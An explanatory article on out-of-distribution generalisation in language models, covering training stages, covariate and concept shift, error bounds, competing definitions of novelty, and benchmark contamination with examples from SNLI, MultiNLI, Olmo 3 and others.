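# Out-of-distribution generalisation in language models and reliance on surface features

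## Training data, test data and the kinds of shift between them

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning system to give right answers on inputs that differ in some stated way from its training data. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, need this ability because no training set contains every question that users will ask. A model that lacks it can still score well on a test by relying on surface features of the text, such as a particular word or a familiar sentence pattern, that correlate with the right answer in the test but not elsewhere. To tell whether a high score reflects generalisation or surface features, one has to know what the training data contained and how the test data differs from it.

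### Training in stages

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its output depends on its parameters, often billions of numbers, which training gradually adjusts to improve the predictions. Developers train the model in stages, and each later stage starts from the parameters produced by the one before.

In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes the training sequence for a family of six models. Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The largest model learned to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages, much of it machine-generated. Mid-training continued next-token prediction on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material,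 with more long documents, reasoning, code and instructions. In post-training, the team used reinforcement learning to train five versions of the model, each in one area such as search or tool use. In this method, the model attempts a task, a checker scores the outcome, and an update makes successful behaviour more likely. The team then merged the five versions and finished with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce demonstrations.

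Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe much the same order on a smaller scale. Pretraining uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-training uses 100 billion, and a further stage uses 50 or 100 billion to lengthen the texts that the model can handle. The model then goes through supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. They also published the data for every stage, which few developers do.

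A language model's training data is therefore several bodies of text with different make-ups. These are not sharply separated, since both teams put instruction data into mid-training to prepare the model for post-training. A test question can be unlike everything in one stage but very similar to something in another, so anyone who calls a question new to a model should name the stage.

### Distributions and the task of natural language inference

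A distribution assigns a probability to each pair of an input x and an answer y. This probability, p(x, y), is the chance that an example drawn at random from a body of data has that input and that answer. In pretraining, x is the text so far and y is the next token, and there are far too many possible inputs to list.

Natural language inference is a more manageable case. The task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) gives the example premise "Two dogs are running through a field." This entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch." It neither entails nor contradicts "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", so that pair is labelled neutral. Here x is the pair of sentences and y is one of the three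 labels.

To build the SNLI corpus, Bowman and colleagues showed photo captions, without the photos, to about 2,500 online workers, who wrote one new sentence for each label. For a tenth of the pairs, four more people chose a label, and the majority label became the official one. All five labels agreed in only 58% of these pairs. Such disagreement persists with better models. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) examined 40 answers that a benchmark counted as errors by Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, and found room for interpretation in every one. For one of those pairs, 31 of 100 human annotators had chosen the same "wrong" label as the model. An input can therefore have more than one plausible answer, and the notation p(y | x), the probability of answer y given input x, allows for that.

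### What a held-out test measures

A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so researchers test it on examples held back from training. SNLI has 550,152 sentence pairs for training, 10,000 for development and 10,000 for the final test, and no caption from the photo collection occurs in more than one part. Bowman and colleagues trained a simple classifier on SNLI that used, among other things, the individual words of each pair. It labelled 99.7% of the training pairs correctly and 78.2% of the test pairs.

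Such a split relies on the assumption that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same distribution and drawing one has no effect on the next. If the training and test examples both meet this condition, the test is in distribution, and accuracy on the test sample is a fair estimate of accuracy on all data of that kind. For a score of 78.2% on 10,000 pairs, the margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points either way at 95% confidence.

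For decades, language-processing researchers tested almost no kind of generalisation but this one, as Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) recount in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review later published in Nature Machine Intelligence. Progress by that measure was fast. Scores on GLUE, a suite of language tests, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 in less than a year.

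The estimate does not show how well a model will do on any other distribution. In *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) trained BERT, an early pretrained language model, on SNLI. It scored 90.4% on SNLI's own test set, 75.5% on MultiNLI, a corpus collected in nearly the same way from other kinds of text, and 56.9% on SICK, an older and largely machine-built set. Part of the drop on MultiNLI is due to harder material, since BERT reached only 84.0% there even after training on MultiNLI itself.

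A held-out test also does not show how a model gets its answers. If the word "sleeping" appeared only in contradictions, a rule based on that word and a rule based on meaning would score the same on every pair containing it, in both the training and test data.

### Covariate, concept and full shift

Any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the test data is a distribution shift, and a test with such a shift is out of distribution (OOD) with respect to that training data. Hupkes and colleagues sort shifts by splitting the joint probability in two:

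p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The first factor is how often each input occurs. The second is the right answer for each input, which in effect defines the task. Either can change without the other.

| Kind of shift | Frequency of inputs | Right answer to a given input | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | changes | stays the same | Training on photo captions, testing on telephone conversations |
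| Concept shift | stays the same | changes | The same sentence pairs, relabelled under another convention |
| Full shift | changes | changes | Training on software reviews, testing on mascara reviews |

Most generalisation research is about **covariate shift**, and MultiNLI includes a test of it by design. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took premises from ten genres and put only five of them, including fiction, travel guides and telephone conversations, into the training set. One test set has new pairs from those five genres. The other has pairs from the remaining five, which include fundraising letters and the official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001. The sentences differ from genre to genre, but "entails" means the same thing in all of them. Such a shift need not reduce accuracy. The best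 of their three models, a neural network that predates large language models, scored 72.3% on the familiar genres and 72.1% on the unfamiliar ones, a gap well within chance for test sets of about 10,000 pairs.

**Concept shift** occurs when the correct label for the same input changes between training and test data. Bowman and colleagues discuss a pair of sentences that each report the sinking of a boat, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they are assumed to describe the same event, but the right label is neutral if they may describe different events. Both conventions have problems. Under the same-event convention, for example, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court would contradict an unrelated sentence about somebody's sandwich. If a training set followed one convention and a test set labelled the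 same pairs under the other, a model that had learned the training convention perfectly would mislabel every pair on which the two conventions differ. Hupkes and colleagues remark that in cases like this it is unclear which answer should count as good generalisation, and they find that researchers mostly treat the shift as an obstacle to remove before testing.

A mild version occurs within SNLI. Most training pairs have only the label given by the person who wrote them, while a test pair's official label is the one that at least three of five people chose. Bowman and colleagues found that the two labels differed in 6.8% of the pairs they checked. Another 2% or so had no majority label, and the researchers left those pairs out of their experiments.

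**Full shift** often occurs in practice when a model is moved to a new subject. Hupkes and colleagues show how the correct answer can flip with the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. A sentiment classifier moved from software reviews to mascara reviews would meet both the flipped phrase and unfamiliar words, such as those for lashes and smudges. The fall in score from SNLI to SICK may be another case. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis examined some of BERT's errors and concluded that SICK seems to use a narrower notion of contradiction, closer to the one used in logic. If so, some of those errors are correct answers by SNLI's standard, and the score of 56.9% understates how well the model did.

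The kind of shift depends on what counts as the input. Adding "mascara review" before "it doesn't run" creates a different input, so the same input no longer has different right answers in the training and test data. Hupkes and colleagues describe this as a common remedy. Extra information in the input turns a concept shift into a covariate shift, or into no shift if the training data had such tags. An instruction in a chatbot's prompt has the same effect because it identifies the task.

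### Two meanings of "label shift"

The term "label shift" has two meanings. Hupkes and colleagues use it for a change in p(y | x), which they note others call concept shift. Most machine learning researchers use it for a change in p(y), the overall frequency of each answer. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the usual definition, in which p(y) changes while p(x | y), the distribution of inputs for each answer, stays fixed.

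Their example is a pneumonia detector. Its makers train it on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease, and then winter brings an outbreak. The disease still produces the same symptoms, but a patient with those symptoms is now more likely to have pneumonia. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of everybody else does. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a patient who coughs has just under a 1% chance of having it. When 5% have it, that chance is 32%. Both p(x) and p(y | x) have changed, so this is a full shift in the scheme above.

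A change in label proportions is also a covariate shift if the input fully determines the label. For example, doubling the share of contradictions in a set of inference pairs on which nobody disagrees changes the balance of labels, but each pair keeps its label. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses "semantic shift" for any change in p(y | x), whether or not p(x) also changes, and includes the arrival of categories absent from training. Below, "concept shift" always means a change in the right answer to the same input.

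### Where shifts come from and where they lie

Hupkes and colleagues applied their scheme to 449 papers with 619 experiments. Besides the type of shift, they recorded its source, which is a matter of how much the experimenters control. Almost half of the studies used natural shifts, between bodies of text that already differed, like SNLI and MultiNLI. Other researchers take one natural body of text and partition it along a line of their choosing, for instance by putting all the long sentences into the test set. Others again generate one side on purpose, usually the test, so that it contains or avoids a certain pattern. In 11% of the studies everything was artificial. A later example is DataAlchemy, an environment in which Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on strings of letters for *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*

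With artificial data, experimenters know exactly what is new in the test but much less about whether the result carries over to real text. More than a fifth of the studies with a practical aim still used artificially partitioned or fully artificial data. Hupkes and colleagues doubt that much can be learned about practical use from such results, and they know of very few studies that compare one source of shift with another.

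A shift also has a place in the sequence of training, which they call its locus. In the experiment above, BERT was pretrained on general text, fine-tuned on SNLI and tested on SICK, and the shift of interest lay between the fine-tuning data and the test data. If the test data had come from SNLI, the only remaining shift would have been between pretraining and fine-tuning, and the score would have shown how well pretraining prepares a model for a new task. When someone tests a pretrained model directly, the shift lies between pretraining and the test. A model with a single training stage has only one possible shift, and some experiments cover several shifts at once. The scheme dates from 2022 and provides for three bodies of data, used for pretraining, training and testing. A model like the largest one in *K2-Horizon*, with mid-training, five branches of reinforcement learning and a final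 round of fine-tuning, has more stages between which a shift can occur than the scheme provides for.

Most of the research concerned fine-tuning or ordinary training, where the experimenters had access to the training data. When studies tested pretrained models directly, Hupkes and colleagues often found an "assumed shift", meaning that the researchers claimed to test generalisation but never checked how the test data related to the training data. A high score in such a study may only reflect the model's familiarity with the material. Sometimes the researchers could not check. For example, BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, includes several that are meant to measure generalisation, but the developers of the models it covered had not made the training data public. The share of assumed shifts grew over the five years before the review, and Hupkes and colleagues suspect that this is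 because general-purpose training corpora keep getting larger. For a model trained on most public text, it is hard even to say what a check should look for.

### Total variation distance

Shifts come in sizes as well as kinds. One common measure of size is the total variation distance. Call the training distribution P and the test distribution Q, both over examples z, where z is an input together with its answer. The distance is the largest disagreement between P and Q about the probability of any set A of examples, and it equals half the sum of all the separate differences:

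TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|

The total variation distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no examples in common. If 60% of the training pairs come from captions and 40% from telephone calls, the test set has half of each, and nothing else differs, the distance is ½ (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1.

The distance between the training and test distributions limits how much worse a model can do on the test distribution. The loss on an example is a number between 0 and B that measures how bad the model's answer is, and the risk is the average loss over a distribution. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then B = 1 and the risk is the error rate.

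1. The test risk minus the training risk is Σ loss(z) · [Q(z) − P(z)].
2. Examples that are rarer in the test than in training contribute zero or less to this sum. Dropping them can only raise it. Call the set of remaining examples S.
3. No loss exceeds B, so what remains is at most B · [Q(S) − P(S)]. By the definition of the distance, that is at most B · TV(P, Q).

Hence test risk ≤ training risk + B · TV(P, Q). If the error rate on the training distribution is 5% and the total variation distance is 0.1, the error rate on the test distribution is at most 15%. At a distance of 1 the bound is 105%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

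Zhao and colleagues state a looser version, with 2B in place of B. They also start from the average loss on the training examples and add a term for sampling error, which is valid only for a model fixed before the sample was drawn. For a training set the size of SNLI's, this term is less than 0.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, yet the word-based classifier of Bowman and colleagues did 21.5 points worse on test pairs than on training pairs from the same corpus. "Training risk" in the bound above therefore has to mean the risk on fresh examples from the training distribution.

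The bound sets only an upper limit on the error rate, so it cannot show that a model will fail. For the same distance of 0.1 as before, the error rate rises from 5% to 15% if the shift moves a tenth of the probability from pairs that the model gets right to pairs that it gets wrong, but it can fall to zero if the shift moves probability the other way. Zhao and colleagues hold that step-by-step reasoning in language models works only as far as the test resembles the training data. Support for that claim has to come from their experiments, since the theorem is just as consistent with no decline at all.

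Hardly any sentence in a fundraising letter occurs word for word in a travel guide, so the total variation distance between MultiNLI's familiar and unfamiliar genres must be close to 1. At that distance the bound allows total failure, yet the accuracy of Williams and colleagues' model changed by only 0.2 points. Total variation distance ignores how similar sentences are, so two that differ by a comma count as no closer than two with nothing in common. Accuracy on the new sentences depends on whether what the model learned still applies to them, which the distance doesn't measure.

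### Why no learner can handle every shift

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that work on the subject must restrict the kinds and degrees of shift it considers, because no model can generalise to test data that bears no resemblance to its training data. Lipton and colleagues make the same point by noting that the training and test distributions may share no support, meaning that no example could occur in both.

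Training data alone cannot guarantee a low error rate on a different kind of text. Imagine two worlds with identical training data, all of it photo captions. The test in both consists of the same pairs of clauses from contracts, but the right label for every pair differs between the two worlds. Training on the same data produces the same model in both. Whatever label the model gives a pair is wrong in at least one world, so the two error rates add up to at least 100%, and in one world the model errs at least half the time. More captions or a better learning method would not change this.

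The solution is to assume something about how the training and test data can differ. Lipton and colleagues assume that each disease keeps its symptoms and that every diagnosis in the test data also occurred in training. With one further condition on the classifier's pattern of errors, they can estimate the new disease rates from test data without diagnoses and correct the classifier to match. Covariate shift is also an assumption. It guarantees that the right answer to a given input has not changed, but this helps little with inputs that never occurred in training. For sentence pairs, people therefore assume that there is an intended rule, ordinary entailment as the task's designers understand it, and that it covers contract clauses as well as captions. It only makes sense to say that a model has generalised, or failed to, relative to some such rule.

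## What counts as out of distribution for a model trained on most public text

An image classifier that has learned only breeds of dog has no right answer for a picture of a cat, but it is hard to say what the equivalent of the cat would be for a model trained on most public text. Almost every prompt of more than a few sentences is new, and a new prompt can still get a sensible answer. For example, someone told a chatbot that a "fnurzle" is a noisy, sparkly, corrugated pink ball of glass, two and a half inches across, and asked what would happen if somebody in a living room let go of one. Probably nobody had written that prompt before, yet the chatbot replied sensibly that the fnurzle would probably shatter.

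Yu and colleagues ask how to define a distribution shift when the pretraining data may already contain parts of the test, or very similar inputs. If a team fine-tunes a pretrained model on one data set and tests it on another, the change in score reflects how the test data differ from everything the model trained on, not just from the fine-tuning set. Yu and colleagues also point to experiments in which training one simple layer on top of a frozen pretrained network beat both retraining the whole network and some methods designed for OOD generalisation. Good scores in such tests may therefore result more from pretraining than from the method under test. Yu and colleagues call the design of a fair test procedure a fundamental open problem.

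"Out of distribution" can be defined in at least seven ways for a model trained on most public text. A useful definition must separate questions the model could answer by recalling its training data from questions that require more than recall, and must let someone classify a question before seeing the model's answer.

### Strings that do not occur in the training data

Under the most literal definition, an input is out of distribution if its exact sequence of tokens does not occur in the training data. Developers check this by searching the training data for runs of text that also appear in a test question.

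Such a search catches verbatim contamination, where test questions appear unchanged in the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found a case in Olmo 3, whose developers published the data for every stage of training. At least 49.5% of the test puzzles in the logic benchmark ZebraLogic appeared word for word in the model's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team had reported a ZebraLogic score and has since fixed the error.

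A string search misses test questions that appear in the training data in different words. For example, MBPP, a benchmark of short programming exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list into a single plain list, and Olmo 3's training data contains a function that does the same thing with a different method and different names. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the question. To find such duplicates, they searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for the texts closest in meaning to each question, then had a language model judge whether each text posed the same task as the question.

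Every MBPP exercise and 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, had at least one semantic duplicate. The usual filters would have caught few of them. The best single filter, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, searches for shared runs of 50 characters. It removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, because the judge missed some real duplicates and the search stopped at the closest matches. But the figures could also be too high. In a check against human labels, the judge wrongly marked up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs as duplicates. With hundreds of candidate pairs per problem, even a small error rate can produce a false match for many problems. A second check by a stronger model reduces this risk, but the exact percentages remain somewhat uncertain.

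Literal novelty also becomes less informative as texts get longer. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* that the word overlap between a long passage and its paraphrase falls to zero, so the paraphrase looks entirely new. The fnurzle prompt also counts as new under the string test, as does most of what people type into chatbots. If nearly everything is out of distribution, the label no longer helps identify difficult inputs.

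### Improbable text

A graded alternative is to call an input out of distribution when its probability under the training data falls below some threshold. A language model can estimate that probability by multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens:

p(x) = p(t₁) · p(t₂ | t₁) · … · p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Every long text has a low probability, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of one in ten, the product is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A fairer comparison uses the average −log p per token, where p is the token's probability, because this average does not automatically grow with length.

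This idea correctly predicted some odd failures in 2023 models. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that training on next-word prediction would affect everything a language model does. They predicted that accuracy would be higher when the task is more common and when the right answer and the input are more probable as text, even for tasks with exactly one right answer. They then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

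One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12, although both are equally hard to undo. GPT-4 recovered the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the shift was 12. It also decoded more accurately when the hidden text was a probable word sequence (51%) than when it was an improbable one (13%). Its accuracy at reversing a list of words was 97% when the answer was probable and 53% when it was improbable.

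The probability of the input had a weaker effect than the probability of the answer. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in the cipher, it got 21% of the probable ones right and 11% of the improbable ones. A definition of out of distribution based only on the input's probability therefore leaves out the stronger influence.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have narrowed these gaps. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first such model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words, a rare task, with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for ordinary acronyms. But it used far more tokens on the rare version, and a gap reappeared when the researchers made a sorting task harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 sorted them into alphabetical order much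 more reliably than into reverse order. In cipher decoding, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

o1 dates from 2024, and those figures do not show how current models would do. A related effect persists in some newer ones. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compares famous probability puzzles with disguised versions that have the same mathematical structure. The models appeared to gain a significant advantage from the familiar wording. The worst results came from models running without step-by-step reasoning, including GLM 5 and Qwen 3.5 Flash.

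Probability can be a misleading measure, as in the same experiment, where some stronger models recognised the original puzzle under its disguise. The new wording was presumably much less probable than the old, but the models may still have recalled the answer. The reverse can happen with arithmetic, since "What is 4,718 times 3,926?" is an ordinary sentence but a model is unlikely to have memorised the answer. A prompt that repeats the word "transom" 1,700 times is very strange text, yet its average probability per token is very high, because after the first few repetitions a language model will predict each further "transom" with near certainty.

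### Distance from the training data

Both paraphrases and disguises suggest comparing meanings instead of words. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The novelty of a text x can then be its distance from the nearest text d in the training corpus C:

novelty(x) = min over d in C of [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(d))]

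Here φ is the embedding model, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Davydov and colleagues use this formula for the outputs of SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public pretraining data, and needed an index of about 20 terabytes to do so. The formula works equally well for inputs.

Raw distances are hard to interpret because they vary with a text's length and subject. Davydov and colleagues therefore compare them with the distances of human-written texts that were not in the training data. When SmolLM continued a 1,000-token passage from a real document, its continuation was about as close to the corpus as human writing. Such a baseline is also needed for inputs, because an ordinary new email is always fairly close to some old one. A prompt would count as out of distribution only if it were much farther from the training data than usual.

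Distance works for the nested-list exercise, where string matching fails. But a text can be close in meaning to a problem without sharing its solution. Of the CodeForces problems, 75.9% had a semantic duplicate somewhere among their closest matches, but the single closest text was a duplicate for only 28.4%. For many of the others, the closest text must have resembled the problem in some way that did not help to solve it.

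An external embedding model also says nothing about how the tested model itself represents the text. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, measured novelty inside the model with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the model's internal state, x, from a short list of active features, ideally ones that people can interpret. An unusual state should require more features, or leave a larger error, or both. They combine the two signs in an "energy score":

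F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ · log[(1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ]

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt state x̂, relative to the median error s on the autoencoder's own training data. In the second term, zᵢ is the strength of feature i and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which that feature is active. A feature active on half the examples adds nothing, since log 1 = 0, and one active on a thousandth of them adds almost seven times its strength.

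To test the approach, the researchers needed inputs that were certainly new to a model. They trained a small version of GPT-2 from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories that should contain no typos. They used single characters as tokens so that a misspelling would not change how the text was split. Then they put one typo into each of a growing share of the words. The number of active features rose almost linearly, and with a typo in every word it was nearly 30% higher than for clean text. This result supports the method because the researchers knew from the training data, before they measured anything, that the inputs were out of distribution.

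They also applied typos to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. With typos in 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typos. The number of active features in Llama also rose. But web text is full of typos, so they can hardly be as new to Llama as they were to the TinyStories model. Llama's autoencoder was trained on a million chatbot conversations rather than on Llama's pretraining data, so the extra features show at most that misspelled exam questions differ from those conversations. Accuracy may also have fallen partly because a typo in a technical term can make a question harder for anyone.

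Another variant uses a boundary around all the training texts instead of the distance to the nearest one. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) builds on the convex hull of the training data in an embedding space, which is the smallest region that contains every training point and every straight line between points in it. A hull can count irrelevant differences as novelty, and it can include regions with no training data. Suppose three yes-or-no properties describe every text, so the eight possible combinations are the corners of a cube. If the training data covers seven corners, the eighth lies outside the hull, even if what makes it new has no bearing on the answer. The centre of the cube lies inside the hull, although no training text is near it. Real embedding spaces have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which leaves far more room for both kinds of mistake.

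### New combinations, structures and tasks

Many researchers would say that the fnurzle prompt is new because it combines familiar things in an unfamiliar way. Hupkes and colleagues define compositional generalisation as the ability to map a new input to the right output by recombining the previously learned elements that make it up. On this definition, an input is out of distribution if each of its parts occurred in training but their combination did not. The same approach extends to new grammatical structures and new tasks. Psychologists have long used invented nouns like "wug" in such tests, to see whether people can form the plural of a word they have never heard.

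To measure this kind of novelty, researchers need a list of elements, a rule for combining them and a search of the training data for each combination. In artificial settings such as DataAlchemy, experimenters generate all the data and can leave out a chosen combination. Suppose a model has been trained to shift letters and to reverse words, but never to do one after the other. It cannot answer a request to do both from a stored example of the whole task, so this definition rightly counts the request as new, even if its wording is ordinary.

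Whether a prompt counts as out of distribution depends on how finely one divides it. Nearly every sentence is a new combination of words. In broader terms, though, the fnurzle prompt describes somebody dropping a glass object, and the training data must contain thousands of such descriptions. Only "glass" matters to the answer, and the pink colour, the corrugation and the noise could change without affecting it. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems. A harder test would use an invented object whose behaviour depends on several of its properties at once.

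Hupkes and colleagues consider it an open question whether and how one can test composition in language models. Compositional tests usually have separate inputs and outputs, such as a phrase and its meaning, but a language model takes in and produces only text.

A familiar question can also be out of distribution if its format or scoring is unfamiliar. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the distribution of an evaluation as a product of prompts, formats and scoring rules, written Q_eval = Q_prompt × Q_format × Q_score. A model might know every fact in a test and still lose marks because the scorer accepts only one layout. The formula is a useful reminder of this, but it implies that the three parts vary independently, which is doubtful because the format of an answer often determines how it can be scored.

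### A shift from the post-training data only

If pretraining covers almost everything, perhaps only the later stages of training have a distribution narrow enough for inputs to fall outside it. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes pretraining data as a weighted mixture of many sources, P_pre = Σ αⱼPⱼ. Nearly any ordinary text fits somewhere in that mixture. Post-training data is much smaller and narrower, so one could define an input as out of distribution if it comes from a different distribution than the post-training examples, regardless of what the pretraining data contained. Any of the methods above could be applied to the post-training data to measure the gap.

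The definition suits behaviour that a model acquires mainly in post-training, such as following instructions or refusing dangerous requests. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data and still fail when its goals or its mode of interaction change. For example, a chatbot post-trained on short exchanges might face a very different situation when it has to work alone for hours with software tools, even if every sentence it reads is ordinary. Its later inputs also depend on its earlier actions, so no fixed test set can fully represent them.

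Some of the results with sparse autoencoders may fit here better than under distance from all training data. Suresh and colleagues report that their method flags successful jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Their autoencoder for Llama was trained on chats, so it detects departures from ordinary conversation, the kind of text used in post-training.

Defining "out of distribution" as absent from the post-training data works badly for knowledge. The opening of the United States Declaration of Independence may well be missing from a model's post-training data, but the web contains many copies. A request to recite it would then count as out of distribution, even though it only requires recall.

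### Novelty to the developers as well

A question can be new to a model even if its developers spent months preparing the model for that kind of question. In the 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes the ability to handle situations that are new to the system from the ability to handle situations that are new to both the system and its developers. Only the second ability rules out the possibility that the developers did the generalising and built the result into the system.

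Suppose a company studies a published puzzle benchmark, writes a program that generates similar puzzles and trains a model on a million of them. Every test puzzle may still be a new string and differ in its details from all the practice puzzles. But a high score would owe much to the developers' knowledge of what kind of puzzles the test would contain. Of the definitions considered here, only Chollet's takes that knowledge into account.

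In practice, nobody can list what a large team of developers has encountered. The nearest substitute is a hidden test of a kind that has never been published, and it becomes less novel with use. Yu and colleagues describe a parallel case from image recognition. ObjectNet used new photographs of objects in unusual positions and against unusual backgrounds, so that no training set at the time could contain them. Later training sets may well include those photographs or similar ones.

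Taken strictly, the requirement also excludes too much, because developers already know that glass breaks, that contracts have clauses and that people write in cipher. If a model learned to decode a rare cipher from a few examples on the web, without its developers' help, it would be odd to say it had not generalised just because one of them had heard of the cipher.

### Defining the term by failure

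All these definitions need information that outsiders often lack. A model's scores are easy to obtain, so it is tempting to infer novelty from them. The simplest version of this approach defines an input as out of distribution (OOD) if the model does badly on it. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar practice in work on detecting failures, which labels misclassified examples as OOD and correctly classified ones as in distribution.

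That label can help someone decide when to trust a deployed system, since a doubtful answer needs checking whatever the reason for the doubt. But as a definition of OOD it is circular. If "out of distribution" means "where the model fails", then "models fail out of distribution" is true by definition, and no experiment could refute or support it. Any task a model succeeded on would count as in distribution, including the rare kind of acronym on which o1 scored 99.9%.

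The definition also wrongly treats ordinary errors as out of distribution. After training on MultiNLI, BERT got about 16% of MultiNLI's test pairs wrong. Those pairs came from the same source as its training data, so the errors occurred because some pairs were difficult or had debatable labels, not because the distribution had changed.

*OODBench*, a more careful case, tests models that take both images and text, using about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a picture contains a certain object. Lin and colleagues define an OOD example by its content, as one where the object is marginal to the scene or looks unusual. To find candidates, they used two models that rate how well a caption matches an image, and picked objects that rated low or lower than some other object. People then checked samples of the result.

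The argument that these examples are OOD for current models has several parts:

1. For open models, Lin and colleagues looked for matching image–text pairs in the training data. For 49 of 50 models, the overlap was at most 5%, even at the upper end of the margin of error.
2. That check used a set built by the same rules from training images, so they also ran a statistical comparison to show that this set and the benchmark have nearly the same distribution.
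3. For closed models, whose training data they could not inspect, they tested whether accuracy was lower on the OOD examples than on the others. It was in every case, and the drops were of similar size to those of the open models.

The circularity objection applies to the last step, the only one that relies on performance. Performance would also drop if small, half-hidden or oddly shaped objects were simply harder to recognise. That difficulty would affect open and closed models alike, so the similar size of the drops does not distinguish the two explanations. The selection method makes the problem worse because it favours examples on which two related models had already done badly.

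The overlap test does not depend on the models' scores, but it supports less than Lin and colleagues conclude. Low overlap shows that the examples are new, but to be out of distribution they must also come from a different distribution. A fresh sample from the training distribution could overlap just as little with the training data. If the closed models trained on data much like that of the open ones, the drop in accuracy would add very little to what the overlap test already shows about them.

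### Contamination, synthetic data and closed corpora

Contamination can also raise a model's accuracy on benchmark questions it has not seen. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the unseen half. Reworded duplicates raised accuracy as much as exact ones. Texts that were close to the questions in embedding space but were not duplicates made hardly any difference.

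In the terms of the previous section, the duplicates had turned MuSR into an in-distribution test. Deleting the duplicated questions from the benchmark would not undo this, because the other questions had become familiar too. Even light contamination has this effect. When duplicates made up 4 in 10,000 training examples, the rate Spiesberger and colleagues estimate for real training data, scores on unseen MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3 and two versions of Qwen.

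They call such gains shallow because scores on a related benchmark, a set of detective puzzles, did not improve. That part of the finding is less certain because Olmo 3 scored 28% on the puzzles, where guessing gives about 24%. A model so close to chance may not show an improvement even if it has learned something general.

The duplicates in this last experiment were synthetic, meaning that a language model had written them. Developers now use machine-written text on a large scale, as the training data of *K2-Horizon* shows, and it can bring a model close to a benchmark without anybody copying a question. Each definition suffers in its own way:

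| Out of distribution means | Effect of contamination and synthetic data | With an undisclosed corpus | With an open corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new string | Reworded copies pass as new | Outsiders cannot search for copies | Anyone can search for exact copies |
| Improbable text | Generated exercises make rare tasks common | Another model has to supply the estimate | Researchers can count how often a task occurs |
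| Distance from training data | Generated variants surround the test questions | There is nothing to measure from | Researchers can find the nearest text at each stage |
| A new combination or task | A generator can run through most combinations | Novelty rests on the tester's guess | A search is possible once someone has listed the elements |
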